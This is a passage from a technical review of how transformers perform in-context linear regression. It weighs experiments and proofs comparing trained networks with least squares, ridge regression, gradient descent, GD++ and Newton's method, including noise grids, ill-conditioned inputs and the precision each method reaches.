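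They tested nine models of handwritten-digit recognition by showing 30 people 720 images on which the models disagreed, along with 100 ordinary images. On the ordinary images, networks trained only to assign labels predicted human judgments better than models that also represent what each digit looks like. On the full set, one of the models that represent appearance did best. No model predicted people's judgments as well as other people's responses did, so even the best candidate was not a correct one. Skrill (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness*, found that two kinds of auditory model make nearly identical predictions for natural sounds, then extended the approach to brain recordings.

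In regression, two reference learners replace the two classifiers, and the transformer replaces the human observer. The search is easier because the learners have explicit formulas, but it needs two changes. First, it has to include the refitting step from T-optimality, because ridge has a free λ, whereas Golan and colleagues compare networks with fixed weights. Second, it has to limit the size of the labels and queries, because OLS and ridge predictions are linear in both, so scaling up either one enlarges any gap between the predictions.

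Searching for prompts on which the transformer departs from one learner tests only whether those two differ. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens (2024)* uses gradients to alter the examples in a prompt until a predictor outputs a chosen wrong value. Alterations computed against OLS tend to mislead transformers too, but those computed against transformers transfer less well to OLS. When only the labels are altered, this asymmetry appears only in the transformers with 12 and 16 layers. These results are evidence that the transformers and OLS compute different functions on such prompts, but they don't identify a better candidate, since a prompt optimized to mislead the transformer may make its predictions differ from those of every reference learner. Prompts chosen to make two learners disagree, with input and label sizes kept close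 to those in training, give a fairer comparison.

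## Tests on the training distribution, with and without label noise

Much of the later debate starts from a 2022 experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, who drew eight-dimensional inputs and weights from standard Gaussians and put 40 examples in each prompt. They tried networks of several sizes, settled on one with 16 layers, trained it for 500,000 steps and tested it on new prompts from the same distribution. Any candidate that is close to optimal should predict much as the transformer does on such prompts, because training has already pushed the transformer towards the best possible predictions.

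### Least squares on noiseless prompts

Without label noise, they compared the transformer with five kinds of reference learner: one-step gradient descent, single-pass gradient descent, ridge regression, OLS and a nearest-neighbour learner. The nearest-neighbour learner averages the labels of the three earlier examples closest to the query, so it doesn't use the fact that the labels are linear in the inputs.

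OLS matched the transformer's predictions most closely, with a squared difference below 0.01 per dimension, and nearest neighbours matched them least closely. The transformer's induced weights were also close to those of OLS.

How much this rules out depends on how far each rival is from OLS, which we can calculate for standard Gaussian inputs. One gradient step is far from OLS because it cannot correct for unequal eigenvalues. With 40 examples in eight dimensions, even the best step size leaves an average squared gap of 9/49 (about 0.18) per dimension. Ridge with λ = 1 is much closer. Its average gap is about 0.03 with 4 examples and 0.001 with 40, so agreement to within 0.01 cannot exclude it on long prompts. The comparison left out gradient descent run to convergence and iterative Newton, either of which would have matched the transformer as well as OLS did.

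Akyürek and colleagues suggested that the transformer agrees with the minimum-norm solution on prompts with fewer than eight examples because of how its training data were generated. The training weights came from a Gaussian centred on zero, so zero is the best guess for any part of w that the examples don't determine. Perhaps the transformer had simply learned the best predictor for its training data, which happens to be OLS when there is no noise.

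### The grid over noise and prior variance

Label noise distinguishes a transformer that has learned to run OLS from one that has learned the best predictor for its training data. When the labels are noisy, OLS still uses a penalty of zero, while the best predictor shrinks its estimates with a ridge penalty of λ = σ²/τ². The experimenter sets both the noise variance σ² and the weight variance τ², so the optimal penalty is known in advance.

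Noise also widens the gap between the candidates, though mainly on short prompts. With σ² = τ² = 1 and 4 examples, the average squared gap between OLS and the optimal ridge predictor is about 0.07 per dimension, compared with 0.03 without noise. With 40 examples, the gap is about 0.001, because the examples outweigh the prior and the penalty hardly matters. Akyürek and colleagues averaged their differences over prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where the penalty has a noticeable effect.

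They varied the noise variance σ² and the prior variance τ² over a grid and compared the transformer's predictions in each cell with those of ridge regression at several penalties. In every cell the best-fitting penalty was the Bayes-optimal one, which rises with the noise but also depends on τ². A transformer that had only learned to shrink its estimates more when labels are noisier would not have matched the optimal penalty across cells that differ only in τ².

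This is good evidence against OLS as a general description of what transformers do on linear regression, but it is weaker evidence for ridge than it may seem. The comparison used a short list of penalties, so it shows only that the transformer is closer to the optimal λ than to the others on the list. Also, by the identity in the first section, any predictor with nearly minimal loss must agree with the posterior mean on most prompts. A successfully trained transformer will therefore agree with the optimal ridge predictor whatever it computes along the way, so a clear mismatch would have been more informative. The grid also cannot distinguish "ridge" from "Bayesian", because they are the same predictor when the weights and noise are Gaussian.

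Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, reject the common reading of the 2022 results that transformers learn least squares. Their evidence comes from prompts outside the training distribution, but the noise grid was already evidence against that reading.

### Depth, and what it means to be nearest

Akyürek and colleagues also varied the number of layers, again without noise. A one-layer transformer was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though they warned that even this was not a good approximation. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched OLS. They described these as three regimes separated by "algorithmic phase transitions", and found a similar progression when they made the network wider instead.

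Some candidate always fits best, even when all of them fit badly, and adding another can change which one it is. For example, on the noiseless prompt with eigenvalues 3 and 0.3 and true weights (1, 1), ten gradient steps of size 0.1 give an estimate that is 0.155 from the best-fitting ridge estimate, 0.165 from the best single gradient step and 0.74 from OLS. An experimenter with only those three candidates would classify ten steps of gradient descent as ridge regression.

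The two-to-four-layer result could have arisen this way, since the list of candidates didn't include gradient descent with several steps. Optimality could explain the match with ridge in the noise grid, but it can't here, because the best penalty on noiseless prompts is zero. A positive penalty therefore describes an error that these smaller networks make. The error resembles shrinkage, but stopping an iterative method early also produces shrinkage.

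Later theory gives an exact result for a simpler network, the single attention layer of Wu and colleagues. Its prediction is the dot product of the query with ΓXᵀy/n, which is exactly the prediction of one gradient step from zero with Γ in place of the step size. This follows from the architecture, without comparing predictions empirically. The 2022 networks, which one step fitted poorly, had softmax attention and further processing after it.

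So the fact that a transformer's predictions are closest to those of one of the candidates tried does not by itself show that it implements that algorithm. For the deep networks, the absolute difference from OLS was also small, which supports the claim that they compute nearly the same function as OLS on noiseless Gaussian prompts, though an error of 0.01 is very large by the standards of numerical software. Akyürek and colleagues also probed the hidden states, which provides separate evidence about the procedure.

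### When ridge is no longer optimal

An experiment can distinguish ridge regression from the Bayes-optimal predictor only if it uses weights or noise for which the two differ. Even then, ridge is still optimal in a weaker sense, which helps in interpreting the later experiments.

OLS, ridge and gradient descent from zero all give estimates of the form Ay, where the matrix A depends only on the inputs. The expected squared error of such an estimate depends on the weights and the noise only through their means and covariances. Suppose the weights have mean 0 and covariance τ²I, and the noise has mean 0, average variance σ² and no correlation between examples. The expected error is then the same as for Gaussian weights and noise with the same means and variances, and in the Gaussian case the best estimate is ridge with λ = σ²/τ². Ridge with this λ is therefore the best learner of the form Ay,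 whatever the shape of the distributions.

A transformer that beats it must therefore respond to the labels nonlinearly. If the weights or the noise have a nonzero mean, however, adding a constant or starting from a better guess than zero may account for the whole gain instead. The argument does not apply if the noise variance is infinite.

### Noise levels that change between prompts

In the 2022 grid, every prompt for a given model had the same noise level, so the network could learn one ridge penalty during training and use it for every prompt. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on prompts whose noise had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The prompt doesn't include the noise level, so the transformer has to infer it from the examples. The posterior mean is an average of two ridge estimates, one for each noise level, weighted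 by the probability of that level given the prompt.

With 20 examples, their transformer came close to the Bayes-optimal error at both noise levels and did better than ridge with any fixed λ. Transformers trained at only one of the levels were near-optimal there and worse at the other, as expected if they had learned a fixed penalty. Bai and colleagues also prove that a transformer with suitable weights can solve the mixed problem by fitting several ridge estimates on part of the prompt and keeping the one that best predicts the rest, but they don't prove that training finds such weights.

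Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, let the noise vary continuously. They used prompts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions, with standard Gaussian inputs and weights. For each prompt they drew the standard deviation σ of the noise uniformly between 0 and a maximum, or picked it from a short list. Their networks were linear transformers, which have attention without softmax and no other layers. They trained three versions with one to seven layers and kept the best of five runs:

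- The full version can learn any attention matrices.
- The diagonal version has only four adjustable numbers per layer.
- GD++, a variant of gradient descent that earlier researchers had found in linear transformers, rescales the inputs between gradient steps and has no term through which the size of the labels can affect the shrinkage.

All three reference learners use ridge regression. Constant ridge has a single penalty, tuned for each noise distribution. Adaptive ridge first fits OLS, estimates σ² from the residuals and uses that estimate as the penalty. Tuned adaptive ridge also multiplies the estimate by a constant and caps it, with the constant and the cap chosen to minimise the test error. The table gives each learner's average squared error minus that of a ridge predictor given the true σ.

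| Learner | σ from 0 to 3 | σ from 0 to 5 | σ from 0 to 7 | σ is 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ridge | 0.161 | 0.365 | 0.530 | 0.222 |
| Adaptive ridge | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| Tuned adaptive ridge | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.021 |
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.530 | 0.222 |
| Diagonal, 7 layers | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| Full, 7 layers | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.010 |

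The full transformer's excess error is less than a sixth of constant ridge's in the first of these columns and less than a seventh in the others. Tuned adaptive ridge comes much closer. The transformer has half its excess error when σ is 1 or 3, but the two are nearly equal when the maximum σ is 5, and tuned ridge does slightly better when the maximum is 3. According to Vladymyrov and colleagues, two-layer networks behave as if there were only one noise level, and the errors at high and low noise fall quickly from three layers on.

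GD++ has almost exactly the same error as constant ridge, and Vladymyrov and colleagues infer that it may be using one noise estimate for all prompts. The argument about linear learners explains why the errors match. GD++ changes the inputs from layer to layer without using the labels, so its predictions are linear in the labels, and no such learner can beat ridge with the best constant penalty, which is the average of σ². GD++ has a lower error than constant ridge at a maximum noise level of 5, but only tuning or sampling error could produce that. The diagonal and full transformers beat constant ridge by a wide margin, so they must respond to the labels nonlinearly.

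The equations for each layer partly show how these networks adjust to the noise level. One term multiplies the labels by a factor that depends on the sum of their squares. With 20 examples in 10 dimensions, that sum averages 220 when σ = 1 and 700 when σ = 5. If we ignore the spread of the eigenvalues, ridge should keep 20/(20 + σ²) of the OLS estimate, or 95% in the first case and 44% in the second. A layer that shrinks the labels more when the sum is larger therefore moves the estimate in the right direction. The sum is an imperfect measure of noise, because large true weights also produce large labels. Another term shortens the effective gradient step when the residuals are large. This evidence for a particular algorithm comes from the network's own equations, but the network is much simpler than a standard transformer.

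The table does not show how close these transformers are to optimal. The comparison predictor is given σ, which a learner cannot determine exactly from a prompt, so even the Bayes-optimal predictor without σ would have a positive score. One could compute that predictor by averaging ridge estimates over σ, which needs only a one-dimensional integral, but it is not among the references. Adaptive ridge is only a modest substitute, because it estimates σ² from just 10 residual degrees of freedom, with a standard error of about 45%, and then treats the estimate as exact.

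The full and diagonal versions also show why equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal predictions. Both score 0.047 when the maximum σ is 5, yet Vladymyrov and colleagues think the two are not the same. When σ is either 1 or 3 in training, the full version has lower error at those two levels, but the diagonal version does better at levels absent from training.

### Other weights, other noise and dependent examples

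Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, change the shapes of the distributions. They train a 12-layer transformer much like that of Garg and colleagues and compare its error with those of OLS, ridge and least-absolute-deviations regression, which minimises the sum of the absolute residuals and so gives outliers less weight. They solve the last of these both by linear programming and by ADMM, an iterative method. They conclude that the transformer matches or beats these methods throughout, but they present the results as error curves and verbal descriptions, without numerical margins.

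| What they changed | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Exponential weights, no noise | Transformer better up to about 30 examples |
| Laplace weights, no noise | Transformer better on short prompts, level from about 25 examples |
| Weights uniform on a sphere, no noise | All methods level |
| Gamma-distributed inputs, Gaussian noise | All methods level |
| Each input correlated with the one before, Gaussian noise | Transformer level with OLS |
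| Bernoulli noise | Transformer slightly better |
| Exponential noise | Transformer better once examples outnumber dimensions |
| Gamma noise | Transformer clearly better at every length |
| Poisson noise | Transformer modestly better from about 10 examples |
| Student-t noise, 2 degrees of freedom | Transformer clearly better |

Drawing w uniformly from a sphere gives a non-Gaussian prior, but this prior cannot separate the candidates. Noiseless examples determine the component of w in their span. The remaining component has a known length, but all its possible directions are equally likely, so its mean is zero, and the posterior mean of w is the minimum-norm OLS solution.

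The transformer does outperform minimum-norm OLS when the weights are exponentially distributed, but perhaps only because it uses the prior mean. With a rate of 1, each weight has mean 1 and variance 1. Minimum-norm OLS guesses zero for the part of w that the examples don't determine, so its squared error there averages 2 per dimension. A learner that subtracted the prior mean before fitting by least squares and added it back afterwards would have an average error of 1. The transformer's advantage therefore shows that it uses the prior, but not necessarily anything more.

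Laplace weights are more informative. Because they have mean zero, minimum-norm OLS is the best learner that is linear in the labels, so the transformer's advantage over it on short prompts implies that the transformer's predictions are nonlinear in the labels. But the comparison omits the learners that suit Laplace weights, which are the posterior mean and methods that penalize the absolute size of the weights, such as the lasso. Least-absolute-deviations regression suits Laplace noise instead. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) studies another non-Gaussian prior, a mixture of linear regressions, and reports near-optimal predictions.

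Cao and colleagues suggest that the transformer identifies the distribution of the weights from the examples in the prompt, but their results do not require this explanation. If each model was trained and tested on the same kind of weights, as in their experiments on inputs, it could have stored the distribution in its parameters. Showing that a model infers the distribution from the prompt requires training it on a mix of distributions, as Bai and colleagues did with noise levels.

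The noise experiments have a similar problem. Bernoulli, exponential, gamma and Poisson noise all have positive means, from 0.25 for Bernoulli to 2 for gamma, but none of the references includes an intercept. A transformer that learned to run OLS and add the average noise to its prediction would beat OLS on these labels. Of the four, gamma noise has the largest mean and the largest reported gain, and in further runs with Poisson noise the gain grew with the mean. The missing intercept may not be the whole explanation, because the variance grew too and further runs with exponential noise show no such pattern. Refitting the references with an intercept would show how much its absence contributes.

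The absolute-deviations references are also not always maximum-likelihood estimators, although Cao and colleagues treat them as such. Exponential noise is never negative, so the likelihood rules out any weights that leave a negative residual, and the references ignore this constraint. It is also unclear which loss the transformers minimised in the noise experiments. Cao and colleagues refer to absolute error in the caption of the results figure but to squared error in the conclusion. This matters for the choice of reference, because the best prediction is the posterior mean under squared error and the posterior median under absolute error.

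Student-t noise avoids the intercept problem because it is symmetric around zero. With two degrees of freedom its variance is infinite, and a single outlier can ruin a least-squares fit. The transformer improved as the prompt grew, while OLS and ridge did not. This is the paper's best evidence that the transformer can do something that OLS and ridge with a fixed penalty cannot. The comparison with absolute-deviations regression is harder to trust. The ADMM version improved somewhat with more examples and the linear-programming version did not, although both minimise the same function. That function generally has a single minimum when there are more examples than dimensions, so at least one of the solvers probably failed to find it.

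The transformer's advantage disappeared at three degrees of freedom. Cao and colleagues explain that the classical estimators regain their efficiency once the noise variance is finite, as it is here. But on long prompts the variance of the OLS estimate is still twice that of the maximum likelihood estimate. Either the transformer, which was trained for 200,000 steps in this run instead of 500,000, failed to exploit that difference, or the error curves were too coarse to show it.

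The results for correlated and gamma-distributed inputs are what the Bayesian account predicts. With Gaussian weights and noise, the posterior mean is the ridge formula for any inputs in the prompt, so knowing how the inputs depend on each other would not improve an optimal learner's predictions. The transformer matched OLS at every strength of correlation, so the experiments don't support the paper's conclusion that transformers are much less sensitive than classical estimators to the geometry of the inputs. The experiments also correlated each input only with the one before it and left the coordinates independent of one another, so they did not produce the very unequal eigenvalues needed to test that claim.

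## Layer-by-layer tests on ill-conditioned inputs

Gradient descent and iterative Newton both converge to OLS, but at different rates, especially when some eigenvalues of S are much smaller than others. Several groups have therefore treated each layer of a transformer as a step and compared how fast the error falls across layers with how fast it falls across the steps of a known algorithm.

### How many steps each algorithm needs

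As we saw, t steps of gradient descent leave a fraction (1 − ηs)^t of the gap to OLS along a direction with eigenvalue s. The step size η has to suit the largest eigenvalue, which makes progress slow along the smallest. If κ is the condition number of S, even the best constant step size needs about

t ≈ (κ/2) ln(1/ε)

steps to bring the largest remaining fraction down to ε. Newton started from a suitable multiple of the identity leaves (1 − 1/κ)^(2^k) after k iterations, so it needs only about

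k ≈ log₂(κ ln(1/ε))

Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S, which replaces κ with κ² in this formula. The table gives the counts for three cases.

| κ | Gap left (ε) | Gradient descent | Newton from αI | Newton from αS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 230 | 9 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 461 | 10 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 23,000 | 16 | 29 |

Gradient descent is a first-order method because it uses only the gradient. Newton's method is second-order because it also uses the curvature, which for squared error is the matrix S. When κ is a hundred times larger, gradient descent is a hundred times slower, but Newton's method needs only 7 or 13 more iterations, so ill-conditioned prompts should make the two easy to tell apart.

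### One layer as one gradient step

The best evidence that a transformer runs gradient descent comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which begins with a single layer of linear attention. Such a layer compares each token with every example, multiplies each example's contribution by the score, and adds up the results. Standard attention first passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1.

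In their construction, each example is one token (xⱼ, yⱼ), and the query is (x, 0). They choose the layer's matrices so that example j has score xⱼ·x and contribution −ηyⱼ in the label position. The layer then changes the query's label from 0 to −(ηXᵀy)·x. One gradient step from zero gives the estimate ηXᵀy, so reversing the label's sign gives that estimate's prediction for x.

The same layer also replaces each label yⱼ with yⱼ − (ηXᵀy)·xⱼ, the part that the new estimate doesn't explain. On the small prompt with η = 0.2, the labels 2 and 4 become 1.6 and 0.8. A second identical layer computes its gradient from these new labels and adds (0.32, 0.32) to the first estimate of (0.4, 1.6). The result, (0.72, 1.92), is the same as after two steps of gradient descent, so stacking layers produces more steps.

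To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained one such layer on noiseless prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions, drawing each input coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1. They compared the layer with one step of gradient descent, whose step size they tuned on 10,000 tasks. The layer's predictions and induced weights almost perfectly matched those of gradient descent.

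The researchers also compared the weights inside the layer, which is stronger evidence. Only products of the layer's matrices affect its output, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this rescaling, the trained weights matched the construction, and a layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either. The trained and constructed layers also did equally well on larger or smaller inputs and when applied repeatedly with a damping factor, which follows if their weights match.

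Later proofs explain the result. Vladymyrov and colleagues credit Ahn and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and colleagues (2023) with showing that the best single layer of linear attention takes one preconditioned gradient step, in which a fixed matrix Γ multiplies the gradient. Fu and colleagues cite Mahankali and colleagues for a similar result about gradient descent.

A symmetry argument shows, in outline, why the best layer takes one preconditioned gradient step. The layer's output is a sum of terms that contain no labels, one label or a product of two. Replacing w with −w flips the sign of every label and of the correct answer, but doesn't change the terms with no labels or two labels. If w and −w are equally likely, those terms can only add error. The one-label terms have the form (ΓXᵀy)·x, which is one preconditioned step. In the experiment of von Oswald and colleagues, swapping input coordinates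 or reversing their signs leaves the distribution unchanged, so the best Γ is a multiple of the identity and the step is ordinary gradient descent.

The match therefore shows that training found the best solution available to this architecture. It does not show that transformers tend to learn gradient descent rather than Newton's method, because one such layer cannot run Newton's method to convergence. The layer cannot come close to OLS either, because a short calculation for these prompts shows that the best single step removes only about half of the squared error in w, whereas OLS recovers w exactly.

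### Deeper linear networks

Networks with more layers no longer match ordinary gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with K layers of linear attention generally had lower error than K steps of gradient descent. GD++ described these networks much better. It replaces each input x with (I − γS)x between steps, where γ is one more number to fit.

For a network that applied the same layer twice, GD++ matched the predictions and error, and averaging the trained and constructed weights again left the loss unchanged. For a network with five different layers, GD++ needed a separate η and γ for each layer. It then matched the predictions almost perfectly, but averaging the weights increased the loss, at least with the simple scaling correction that had worked before. The evidence for the five-layer network therefore comes more from its predictions than from its weights. Networks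 with softmax attention and layer normalization also resembled the construction, though less closely and after slight changes to the architecture.

Another of their experiments suggests that not every layer performs a gradient step. Most studies put an input and its label in separate tokens, but the construction needs them in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, it matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its error fell to that level, the first layer's output at each token came to depend strongly on the next token. They infer that the first layer copies each input and its label into one token, leaving only the second layer to take a step.

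### Newton's method and the 12-layer transformer

Fu and colleagues tested a more standard transformer, the 12-layer softmax network of Garg and colleagues, on noiseless prompts of up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. They read a prediction from every layer through a retrained readout. The error fell from layer to layer, and faster and faster between layers 3 and 8, as in Newton's method. Gradient descent with a fixed step size reduces the error much more slowly.

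From layer 3 to layer 9, the number of Newton iterations whose errors were most similar to the transformer's rose by about three per layer, while the best-matching number of gradient steps grew roughly exponentially. After layer 9, the transformer and Newton were both close to OLS, and the trend stopped.

They repeated the experiment with inputs whose covariance had a condition number of 100, with half of its eigenvalues equal to 100 and half equal to 1. They drew new eigenvectors for every prompt, so no fixed rescaling of the inputs could remove the imbalance. The next table gives approximate best matches from their similarity scores. They tested gradient descent only at widely spaced step counts, and neighboring counts often had tied scores.

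| Layer | Newton, equal variances | Gradient descent, equal variances | Newton, condition number 100 | Gradient descent, condition number 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| 5 | 8 | 50 | 9 | 200 |
| 6 | 10 | 50 | 13 | 700 |
| 7 | 14 | 200 | 18 | 2,300 |

The full transformer matched about 21 Newton iterations on the ill-conditioned prompts, where gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. A 12-layer network that took one ordinary gradient step per layer could not have done this. Even with a separate step size for each layer, optimized for eigenvalues anywhere between 1 and 100, 12 steps could leave 18% of the gap to OLS in the worst direction. With the best constant step size, they would leave 79%.

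The transformer also matched about 21 iterations on prompts with equal variances, and Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that ill-conditioning barely slows it down. But the two sets of prompts differ less than one would expect from the covariance's condition number of 100, because the algorithms work with S, not the covariance. With 40 examples, the condition number of S is around 34 for equal variances and roughly 1,700 for unequal ones. With 20 examples of equal variance, it is typically in the thousands. Both experiments therefore include very ill-conditioned prompts.

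The count of 21 may also partly reflect numerical error. In both experiments, the match gets worse when Newton runs longer. On the ill-conditioned prompts, its similarity to the last layer falls from 0.988 after 21 iterations to 0.975 after 23. An algorithm that has converged to OLS should stay there, so rounding errors in the Newton runs are a likely cause of the drop. These errors could also explain why the best match comes at a similar iteration count in both experiments.

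Fu and colleagues also compared the transformer with three other methods:

- **BFGS** builds up an approximation to the inverse curvature from successive gradients. Its best-matching step count rose steadily from layer 6 to layer 11 on equal variances, and from layer 4 to layer 11 on ill-conditioned inputs.
- **L-BFGS** saves memory by keeping only the most recent updates, and converged more slowly than the transformer.
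- **Conjugate gradient** needs a number of steps proportional to the square root of κ. Layers 6, 7 and 8 matched about 7, 14 and 29 of its steps, so it too fell behind the transformer.

Because BFGS fit the pattern as well as Newton did, the paper claims only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. The evidence against conjugate gradient also calls for caution. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient reaches the OLS solution within 20 steps in 20 dimensions, so a match with 29 steps is little evidence about its theoretical rate.

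Transformers with one head per layer or with 24 layers gave similar results. With label noise of standard deviation 0.1, the transformer also kept pace with a version of Newton's method that inverts S + λI, as ridge regression requires.

They also prove that a transformer can run Newton's method. In their construction, each token stores both xⱼ and Txⱼ, where T is the current approximation to the inverse of S. Attention computes the product TST, and the rest of the layer completes the update 2T − TST. The required hidden state size is proportional to d. In a separate experiment with d = 20 and one head per layer, transformers with hidden states of size 32 or 64 matched OLS, but smaller ones did not.

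But this construction can't be what the trained transformer runs. It needs k + 8 layers for k iterations, so 12 layers would allow only four, whereas the trained transformer matched 21. Unlike the trained transformer, it also computes the Newton updates using attention that has no softmax and lets every position attend to the whole prompt. The proof shows that transformers can compute second-order updates efficiently, but not how the trained one does it.

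### Why GD++ is also fast

These results count against ordinary gradient descent but not against GD++, which can be faster. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the number of layers GD++ needs grows only with log κ + log log(1/ε), as in Newton's method.

We can see why by following one direction of the inputs, with eigenvalue s. A GD++ layer does two things:

- The gradient step multiplies the remaining gap to OLS by 1 − ηs.
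- The change to the inputs replaces s with s(1 − γs)².

Ordinary gradient descent leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, but GD++ can bring them closer together before the next step. If γ is one third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, the largest falls to 4/9 of its size while very small ones hardly change, so the condition number falls by a factor of about 2.25. If γ is adjusted at each layer to the new largest eigenvalue, a condition number of 100 falls to about 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003 over eight layers.

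The last few values approach 1 very quickly because, when the smallest eigenvalue is below the largest by a small fraction δ, the next layer reduces that fraction to about (3/4)δ². Bringing a large condition number close to 1 takes a number of layers proportional to its logarithm, and after that the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each layer. Once the eigenvalues are nearly equal, one gradient step of the right size almost reaches OLS. After the eight transformations above, such a step leaves 0.3% of the gap. Ordinary gradient descent would need about 280 steps to get that close.

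GD++ can match the speed that Fu and colleagues measured, about three Newton iterations per layer. With a larger γ, one GD++ layer can divide a very large condition number by almost 6.75. A Newton iteration roughly doubles the fraction of the OLS weight recovered in the thinnest direction. Since 2^2.75 is about 6.75, one GD++ layer can make as much progress as nearly three Newton iterations. The measured speed therefore fits GD++ as well as it fits Newton's method.

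The covariance in the ill-conditioned experiment suits GD++ particularly well because it has only two distinct eigenvalues. Suppose that S has eigenvalues of exactly 10 and 0.1. A transformation with γ ≈ 0.09 turns both into 0.098, and one gradient step then reaches OLS, so two layers are enough whatever the directions of the eigenvectors. The eigenvalues in the actual experiment varied between prompts, so two layers would not have been enough. A covariance with eigenvalues spread evenly between 1 and 100 would still be a harder test.

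These calculations assume good settings, and the theorem does not show that training finds them. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, trained linear transformers matched GD++, which is evidence that training finds something similar in those models. Nobody has shown this for the softmax transformer of Fu and colleagues.

### What remains of the dispute

Both groups reject ordinary gradient descent as the algorithm that deeper networks run. Von Oswald and colleagues call their replacement, GD++, a variant of gradient descent that corrects for curvature, while Fu and colleagues call theirs a second-order method. Fu and colleagues say in a footnote that the GD++ result supports their own claim, so much of the disagreement is about which name to use. GD++ takes a gradient step in every layer, but it also uses S to reshape the inputs, so the known limits on how fast gradient-only methods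 can converge don't apply to it.

How each layer improves on the one before is still an open question. All of these methods multiply Xᵀy by a polynomial in S. One more gradient step raises the polynomial's degree by one, a Newton iteration roughly doubles it, and a GD++ layer roughly triples it. The number of matching steps can't identify the polynomial, particularly because k Newton iterations can make the same predictions as 2^k gradient steps. Measuring each layer's shrinkage factor at many eigenvalues would be more informative, because the methods produce curves of different shapes even when they converge at similar speeds.

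The question also arises in logistic regression, where each label is yes or no and the model predicts the probability of a yes. The curvature of the loss then depends on the current weights, so inverting one fixed matrix isn't enough. Giannou and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-Context Newton's Method?*, prove that transformers with linear attention and ReLU layers can still approximate Newton's method for this problem, with a number of extra layers that grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. They also show that two layers of linear attention are enough for one Newton iteration of matrix inversion. Like the construction for linear regression, these results show what a transformer can represent, not that training produces it.

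Fu and colleagues ran experiments on nonlinear problems, with labels generated by small neural networks. The transformer again improved much faster per layer than gradient descent, but its predictions were much less similar to gradient descent's than they had been in linear regression. When the label-generating network used the tanh function, the first five layers seemed only to prepare the data, and the rapid improvement began after them.

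### Problems with reading a prediction from every layer

During training, only the last layer has to produce a prediction, so the other layers need extra readouts. Although these readouts are linear, fitting them can add real computation. Suppose a network takes two ordinary gradient steps with η = 0.1 on prompts where S always has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and that its hidden state keeps both predictions. In the direction with eigenvalue 0.1, the predictions recover only 1% and 1.99% of the OLS weight. But 100 times the second prediction minus 99 times the first equals the OLS prediction exactly. A fitted readout could learn this combination, which would make the second layer appear to have converged.

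Fu and colleagues have some evidence that their readouts did not create the whole trend. They applied the same method to an LSTM, which processes a sequence one item at a time. Its predictions did not improve across layers, and a readout on the first layer did as well as the full ten-layer network, so retraining the readouts does not always produce a steady improvement. They also matched Newton's method with gradient descent and with itself, and found the expected exponential and linear trends, respectively. This checks how they count steps, but it involves no readouts. A more direct check would be to build a transformer that takes one gradient step per layer, fit readouts to it, and see whether the method counts one step per layer.

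The last layer's original prediction is already close to OLS, so the evidence against one gradient step per layer holds without the extra readouts. The more specific claim of three Newton iterations per layer depends on them.

Choosing the best number of steps separately for each layer also adds flexibility, because every layer gets its most favorable match, even if that match means little. In the first two layers on equal-variance inputs, the transformer's errors have a similarity of 0.92 to those of one Newton iteration, but the cosine between the induced weights is essentially zero. The transformer has learned almost nothing about w by then, so the high similarity comes mostly from error that both share.

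Newton does not clearly score higher than gradient descent in the last layer either. On equal-variance inputs, similarity of errors is 0.994 for Newton and 0.987 for gradient descent, but similarity of induced weights is 0.974 for Newton and 0.978 for gradient descent. On ill-conditioned inputs, similarity of errors is 0.988 for Newton and 0.986 for gradient descent. Close scores are expected because both methods converge to OLS. The case against ordinary gradient descent therefore depends on how many steps it needs to reach these scores.

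### The precision gap

An algorithm that keeps converging should eventually reach the limit of the computer's numerical precision. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers reach this limit. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions, which OLS solves exactly.

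At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding gradient steps did, in line with the earlier results. The improvement then slowed, and going from 32 to 64 layers made little difference. The best transformers reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸, or a typical error of about 0.0001. Gradient descent reached about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of the 32-bit arithmetic used, so the transformers' squared error was almost a million times larger.

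Newton's method, by contrast, should go from four correct digits to about eight in one more iteration, or to as many as the arithmetic allows. Fu and colleagues had also noticed slow improvement in the last layers, and suggested that training does little to reduce the error further once it is tiny. Liu and colleagues found evidence that the architecture is partly responsible.

They broke gradient descent and Newton's method into three operations: moving data between tokens, applying a linear map, and multiplying numbers. They then trained transformers on each operation separately. Two layers were enough to reach a squared error of 10⁻⁸ on moving data and on linear maps. For multiplication, eight layers reached only 10⁻⁶, and wider layers or more attention heads helped little. They also proved that one layer of softmax attention with a single head can't exactly multiply two numbers, or even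 square one, for all inputs. Gradient descent needs products throughout, for example to compute Xᵀy from the inputs and labels. Linear attention computes them directly, which is why the construction of von Oswald and colleagues is exact.

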